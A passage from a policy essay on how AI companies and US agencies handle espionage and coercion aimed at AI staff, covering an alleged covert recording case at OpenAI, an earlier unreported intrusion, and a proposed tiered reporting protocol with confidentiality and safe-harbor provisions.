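- **November 24.** Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.
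- **December 3.** A court was due to hear prosecutors' request to revoke his release.

His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with acting for a foreign government or stealing trade secrets. The week before his release, they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had done either.

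The government's public statements had suggested something more serious. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the arrest to protecting American technology "from foreign threats." In November, prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. According to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026), they also said a member of the Saudi military had paid for his wife and son's flight several days after his arrest. Prosecutors cited these links to argue that he might flee. The links are weak evidence of spying, since many Saudis abroad know people who work for their government.

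The evidence that Alfozan recorded meetings is stronger, though still untested. A prosecutor told the court that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, and that dozens captured OpenAI meetings. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that he allegedly uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, made AI transcripts and renamed the files by content. Prosecutors said many of the recordings contained "what may be trade secrets." Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors quoted by IANS said that what he meant to do with the files "remains under investigation."

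OpenAI could not have learned most of this alone. It copied the memory card from the conference room but couldn't recover or decrypt any of the files. The company could review its own cameras and the questions he had asked its internal assistant, but only investigators could search his personal computer. OpenAI also had no power to stop him from leaving the country, and the FBI says he and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia.

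OpenAI watched the room for several days instead of confronting him at once, which also gave investigators better evidence of who had planted the device. A company that had to announce the discovery publicly within four days might have lost the chance to gather that evidence.

None of the cyber or AI laws clearly required OpenAI to call the FBI. The recorder drew power from a television, and nothing in the public account shows that it connected to OpenAI's network. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI told CBS News that it had no indication that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (*FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*). The contractor rules may have applied, because OpenAI has agreed to put its models on classified military networks and a hidden microphone is a fairly clear sign of possible espionage.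 Executives also used the room to brief government officials, so OpenAI had good reason to call the FBI whether or not the law required it.

### The intrusion that OpenAI did not report in 2023

OpenAI had handled an earlier theft differently. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The newspaper's sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

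Executives told employees at a company meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the Times, the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners, and they did not consider the theft a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

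The first reason would satisfy many lawyers, since most breach laws protect personal data. The second is weaker, because a company can rarely tell who a hacker works for, and the FBI has better means of finding out. A private individual can also sell what he steals to a government. The executives may have had good evidence of who the hacker was, but the Times did not report any.

Some employees worried that China could steal the company's secrets in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to prevent this. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and he said the dismissal was partly for political reasons. The company said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

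The two cases are some evidence that OpenAI has become more willing to report, but they differ in other ways. The 2026 case involved a physical device and a suspect who was still coming to work, and OpenAI had contracts with the military. The 2023 case involved an outside hacker whom OpenAI considered harmless, and ChatGPT was only a few months old. OpenAI might still decide not to report a similar hacker today.

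The newer laws would not necessarily require OpenAI to report the intrusion. Nobody died, so SB 53 would not apply, and securities rules don't cover a company whose shares aren't public. CIRCIA might require a report if its final rule were in force and the loss counted as substantial. Under the European code, OpenAI would have to decide whether the theft of conversations about its models was a serious cybersecurity breach. The intrusion exposed algorithmic insights, which most reporting laws were not written to protect.

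### Who receives a report now

Since 2025 the US government has closed one body that dealt with technology theft and created two others. The Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in early 2023 to prosecute people who stole or illegally exported advanced technology. It had brought charges in 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people cited in the New York Times investigation that IANS summarizes.

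The strike force mainly helped prosecutors and investigators work together, so even while the strike force existed, companies would normally have reported threats to the FBI. Its closure matters more for what happens after a report, because cases that involve both stolen trade secrets and illegal exports need the two departments to cooperate, and they have lost the group set up to help them do that. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology.

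Several former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Clayton chairs the larger of the new bodies, the Super Intelligence Force. The Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force supports it. Attorney General Todd Blanche created the task force in a memo dated October 13, the day the court unsealed the charge against Alfozan, and the department announced it on November 5. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It also took over the staff and open matters of an AI task force the department had announced in January.

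National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the six functions the memo gives the task force. They include organizing criminal and civil cases, preventing investigations from interfering with each other and recommending which threats prosecutors should prioritize. None of the six is taking reports from companies or their employees. Prosecutors tell the task force about AI cases when it asks them to, though they can skip this in an emergency.

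A threatened engineer or her employer should report the threat to the FBI, after calling 911 if someone is in immediate danger. A cleared contractor must also tell the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes reports of computer break-ins, but it has lost many staff to job cuts and had gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader by December 2026, according to The Straits Times.

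The FBI's place on the task force could help a report of a threat reach the officials who track AI espionage nationwide. It could also make companies more cautious about reporting. The task force coordinates cases against companies that break the law as well as cases against spies, and its published functions include no limit on using a victim's report against the company that made it. An AI company in a dispute with the government or under investigation by it may hesitate to explain how an adversary got to one of its engineers.

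## A reporting protocol, step by step

An engineer who receives a threat at 11 p.m. needs to know whom to call, and whoever answers needs to know what to do next. Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI companies tell regulators whether they have confidential reporting channels for employees who believe someone is targeting them, but leave the design of those channels to the companies. The protocol below is an example based on existing practice and published proposals. It is not a standard in force, and its deadlines are suggestions.

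### The seven steps

1. The employee reports by a route the adversary can't watch. He may be reading her email or have software on her phone, so she should speak to someone in person or borrow a phone. The company can give all staff a card with two numbers, one for its support officer and one for an outside lawyer. If she has only her own phone, she can ask for a meeting with an agreed phrase, such as a question about a parking permit.

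2. A trained officer checks for immediate danger. The officer asks where she and her family are, whether anyone is with her, and when the adversary expects an answer. If someone may get hurt, the officer calls the police before asking anything else. Otherwise the next questions are what the adversary wants and what she has already given him.

3. The company pauses her riskiest access without penalty. Her pay, title and visa sponsorship stay the same. Someone on duty at all hours needs the authority to do this, because Gekker and colleagues point out that a good response depends on knowing in advance who may take disruptive action. The pause should look routine, since an adversary who notices it may guess that she has reported him.

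4. She and the company keep the evidence. She saves the original messages, account names and payment details, and writes down any conversations while she remembers them. She doesn't reply to the adversary until investigators have advised her.

5. The company decides what to tell the police, counterintelligence officials or a government customer. A small group makes the decision after hearing any objection from the employee. A customer needs to know if she could have altered a model on its systems, but seldom needs her name.

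6. The agency answers. It confirms that it has the report, names a contact, and says whether the company should wait before confronting anyone. If no answer comes in time, the company calls a second official whom it chose in advance.

7. The company restores or changes her access by a date it set when it paused it. Someone outside the investigation makes this decision and gives her the reasons in writing.

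The company should rehearse all this, including by calling its own number at 3 a.m.

### Three levels of severity

| Tier | Trigger | Inside the company | Report to outsiders | Answer to request from the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Someone is in immediate danger, or an adversary may have working access to model weights or a government system | Cut the access within 15 minutes | Police at once if anyone is in danger; FBI within an hour; affected government customer within four hours | A named agent within an hour |
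| Serious | Someone has made a threat or demand, or a foreign government has asked relatives about her work | Pause the riskiest access within an hour; meet her the same day | FBI within 24 hours, or sooner if the adversary's deadline is sooner | A named contact within one working day |
| Watch | An odd contact, with no threat or demand | Reply to her within two working days; leave her access alone | A monthly summary to the FBI, or sooner if several employees describe the same person | A summary every three months of what the reports showed |

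The deadlines for the first two tiers are shorter than the days or weeks that California and the European code allow for most incidents. Those rules mostly cover harm that has already happened, whereas a company that hears about a threat early can still prevent the harm. A blackmailer may give his victim one day, and he can use a stolen password within minutes. The company therefore cuts off access before it contacts the FBI or a customer, but it calls the police first if anyone is in danger.

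A company can meet a short deadline if the first report is allowed to be incomplete. DoD's *Mandatory and Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* asks defense contractors for whatever they can find out within 72 hours and lets them add the rest later. The FBI can likewise start with a phone number and a deadline.

The Watch tier's triggers resemble those that cleared contractors already use. DCSA (2021) tells contractors' employees to report business contacts who ask for information outside the scope of a contract, and anyone who asks about coworkers or job duties. Employees can recognize these triggers without deciding whether the person is a spy.

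Air traffic control shows why a company shouldn't treat every report as an emergency. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), cites research estimating that 81–87% of the alerts warning controllers of a possible collision were nuisance alerts. The alerts look and sound the same however serious the conflict is, and frequent false alerts may dull controllers' responses. The controller that night reacted about six seconds after the alert began, so nuisance alerts don't explain the crash by themselves, but the board still recommended alerts that show severity.

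### Two invented cases

Darya can copy her company's model weights. Her mother calls from abroad to say that two security officers came to the apartment, asked what Darya works on, and left a phone number, but made no demand.

Tom, a researcher at the same company, has an intimate video call with someone he met on a dating app. The next day he receives a recording of it. The sender demands Tom's notes on an unreleased training method within 48 hours and threatens to send the video to his family and colleagues if he refuses.

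Both cases belong in the Serious tier, so the company pauses Darya's and Tom's riskiest access within an hour. The company's officer then needs to ask Darya whether her parents can move freely and when the officers might return. With Tom, the officer should ask directly whether he has thought of harming himself. The FBI has linked this kind of blackmail to suicides among teenagers, and although the risk to adults is less clear, asking does no harm.

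Telling more people can weaken the threat against Tom, but it could hurt Darya's parents. Their government may be listening to their calls, so she shouldn't tell her mother about the report or ask her to photograph the officers' card.

Tom's report to the FBI should therefore include his name and the blackmailer's accounts, but nobody at the company needs to watch the video. The report should go quickly. US investigators can order an online service to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they seek a court order, but they can't preserve what the service has already deleted.

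In Darya's case, the company can first describe the visit to the FBI without giving her name, her job or her parents' city, and ask whether other companies' staff have had similar visits. She can then decide whether to speak to an agent. The FBI can do less with a nameless report, but if a report naming her leaked, it could hurt people whom neither the FBI nor the company can protect. The company should override her wishes only if she has already given the officers something important or someone's life is in danger. If she has a security clearance, the contractor rules may require a fuller report whatever she prefers.

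Tom also has legal and technical help that Darya lacks. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish someone's intimate images without consent, or to threaten to do so in order to extort them. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. StopNCII, a free service, creates a digital fingerprint of an image or video on the victim's own device, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to block copies. Neither the law nor StopNCII can stop the blackmailer from emailing the video to Tom's colleagues.

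Tom can probably have his access back within days, once he has secured his accounts and investigators have confirmed that he sent nothing. If the blackmailer publishes the video, it will be painful for Tom, but the blackmailer will have little left to threaten him with.

Darya's situation may never be resolved, so "until the threat is over" could mean years. Within 30 days, the company should decide whether she can keep her role if other people must approve every copy of the weights. If she can't, it should offer her equally good work without access to the weights.

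### Confidentiality and safe harbor

The best evidence that people will report things that could damage their careers comes from aviation. Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots report their own mistakes to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system generally gets more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

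The pilot's identifying details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof that the pilot reported, and normally keeps no copy. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA pays for the program, so it is not a neutral source, but the steady flow of reports suggests that pilots believe the claim. NASA also bars the system's analysts from working for the FAA or airlines.

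A federal regulation bars the FAA from using pilots' reports to punish them. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from another source, it may still record a violation. But a pilot who reported the mistake within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, unless the FAA has found that pilot in violation during the previous five years.

An AI company can't simply copy this system, because blackmail is a crime. NASA tells people not to report crimes through it, and passes any such reports to the Justice Department with the names attached. Anonymity would also do little for an engineer who needs a guard tonight. The limits on how officials may use a report are more relevant.

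A safe harbor is a legal promise that reporting in good faith will not be used against the person or company that reports. For threats to AI staff, it would need several parts, because no single organization can make all the promises:

- The company promises not to punish an employee for the secret she reveals, unless it is serious misconduct, or for what she gave up under threat before reporting promptly.
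- Agencies promise not to use her report in immigration or clearance decisions.
- Regulators promise not to use the company's report as evidence against it, though they may still act on what they learn elsewhere.
- Prosecutors promise not to charge her for minor acts she committed under threat.

The company can make the first promise today. The others would be most reliable in a statute, since an agency can change its own policy. None of the promises should cover theft that began before the threat.

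A strict deadline like the FAA's could backfire in a blackmail case. If protection ended completely after 72 hours, an employee who had hesitated for four days would have a new reason to keep quiet. Reducing the protection gradually would work better, because she would always be better off reporting today than tomorrow.

### Shame and fear of deportation

The evidence from aviation applies less well to people in Tom's position. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude may feel embarrassed, but most pilots have made mistakes, and the report doesn't reveal anything about the pilot's sex life. Tom might report sooner if he could choose whom to tell and knew beforehand that nobody would ask to see the video. A company can publish an invented case like his to show staff what would happen if they reported.

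An employee on a work visa needs a written promise that the company will keep employing and sponsoring her while it looks into the threat. She also needs an immigration lawyer who represents her and is paid by the company. The US offers a U visa to some victims of crimes such as blackmail and extortion who help investigators, but only 10,000 victims a year can get one and applicants wait years, so it is a poor substitute for the employer's promise.

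### Warning other companies

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. As a result, NASA's reporting system began in 1976.

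AI companies could repeat this failure. If a recruiter tries the same story on engineers at five companies, each security team sees only one odd conversation. Better sharing of incidents and threats was the second most important AI security priority for Gekker and colleagues' experts. One proposal is an information sharing and analysis center, like those banks and energy companies already use to warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinates some of the leading AI companies, but Gekker and colleagues find gaps in its membership and in how it shares security information.

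A useful warning describes the adversary's accounts, story and methods, and leaves out the victim. In a small industry, even a description like "an engineer with parents in a certain city" might fit only one person, so the center should remove such details or wait until it has several similar cases. The center would also be an attractive target for spies.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share signs of cyberattacks. The act's definition of those signs includes methods of making a user "unwittingly" defeat a security control, such as phishing. A blackmailed engineer knows what she is doing, so the act may not cover a warning about her blackmailer unless he also attacked a computer system. The act's original term ended in September 2025 and Congress has since relied on short renewals, so a company should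 check whether the act is still in force.

Warnings from the government would help too. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios promised to alert AI companies to foreign threats and let them coordinate their defenses. He was referring to rivals who copy a model by collecting its answers, so it isn't clear whether the promise covers threats to staff.

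### When the employer is the problem

An employee can't safely use the company's reporting line if the adversary has recruited her boss, or if executives want to hide a theft before selling shares. RAND's list of attack methods includes leaders who knowingly let an outsider in.

Airlines partly address this by sharing control. Many have their own reporting programs in addition to NASA's system, and run them jointly with the FAA and usually a labor union. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 programs at 262 operators. Most AI engineers have no union, but an outside lawyer whom executives can't dismiss could take the union's place.

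The employee also needs a way to report without going through the company. Employees of cleared contractors can already report a suspicious conversation to a DCSA counterintelligence representative instead of their own security officer. An AI company could list the local FBI office's number and a board member's on the same card as its own reporting number. A system built for learning from reports can't serve this purpose, and NASA (2017) says that its own is not meant for whistleblowing.

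### Too many reports and too few answers

A company that encourages reports will receive many trivial ones. Aviation handles this by having specialists sort the reports. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 safety alerts, about one for every 246 reports, and the FAA's *Business Rules* notes that less than 20% of reports enter the database. So most reports lead to no visible action, but people keep sending them.

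A report can also be useful when there is no spy. At DCMA, the agency that manages the Pentagon's contracts, the insider-threat program had received 292 reports by 2019. Many did not describe a credible threat, but some identified employees who needed help and returned to full work after getting it.

Reports that nobody acts on are a worse problem. After the Washington collision, investigators found 15,214 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 of airliners and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport, about 13 a day. Homendy said the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers who had raised concerns.

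An NTSB investigator said the FAA had mostly reviewed these events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, so "the pattern was missed," according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. She also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility look bad. These problems arose among the FAA's own staff even though the agency had backed a trusted reporting system for pilots.

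This is a reason for AI companies to have someone read all the Watch reports together each month and look for repeated names, stories and places. It is also a reason to insist on a reply from the agency. The FBI often can't discuss an investigation, but it can confirm that it received a report and say whether it needs anything else. Without a reply, security officers may conclude that reporting achieves nothing. The company should reply to its own employees for the same reason, even if only to say that the woman at the conference really was a recruiter for a rival.

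### Leaks and political misuse

A hostile intelligence service that obtained the reports would learn which employees have secrets, debts or vulnerable parents. The company should keep names separate from the accounts of what happened, record everyone who opens a file, and delete details it no longer needs. If a report leaks, the company should tell the employee at once, because she may have to warn her family.

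Frazier writes that his plan for AI experts to share information with the FBI and other agencies depends on the experts trusting officials to protect that information and not use it for political or institutional ends. That trust is hard to assume when a company is in a public dispute with the government. Officials could use a report about a foreign engineer's parents to argue for a ban on foreign staff, or leak a report about an executive's affair to embarrass a critic.

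A company can lower this risk by having an outside lawyer make the first report without naming the employee, except in an emergency. Congress could do more by passing a law that limits use of the reports to protecting people and investigating the adversary, and lets victims sue officials who break it. The law would work only if somebody could discover misuse, so an inspector general should regularly check who has read the reports.

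### Should reporting be mandatory?

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that a company's interests differ from the public's. A company about to sell shares has good reason to keep quiet about a spy, but its silence leaves competitors and government customers exposed. OpenAI's decision not to tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion shows that a company may also misjudge how much an incident matters to others. A legal duty would make it harder for an executive to suppress a report, and no company would look worse than its rivals merely for reporting an incident.

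The best argument for voluntary reporting is that the process depends on a frightened person whom nobody can force to speak. If Darya knows that telling her company will automatically send her name to the FBI, she may tell no one. The company would then comply with a mandatory reporting law without ever learning of the threat.

Mandatory reporting can also produce too many reports. US banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions, and since regulators can punish them for missing one, they have reason to report anything doubtful. They filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, found in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of its members' reports. That figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because the group wants lighter rules and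 investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

Aviation has both voluntary and mandatory reporting. Pilots choose whether to write to NASA, but doing so doesn't excuse anyone from reports that other rules require. AI companies could have a similar division, in which the law requires the company, but not the employee, to report. The company would have to report every emergency, and every serious demand for model weights or for access to a government system, within the deadlines above. Outside an emergency, it could leave out the employee's name unless she agreed to include it. Reporting anything in the Watch tier would stay voluntary.

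Under this compromise, investigators would sometimes lose time while an employee decided whether to speak to them. But they would still learn more than they do from an employee who is too afraid to tell her company anything.
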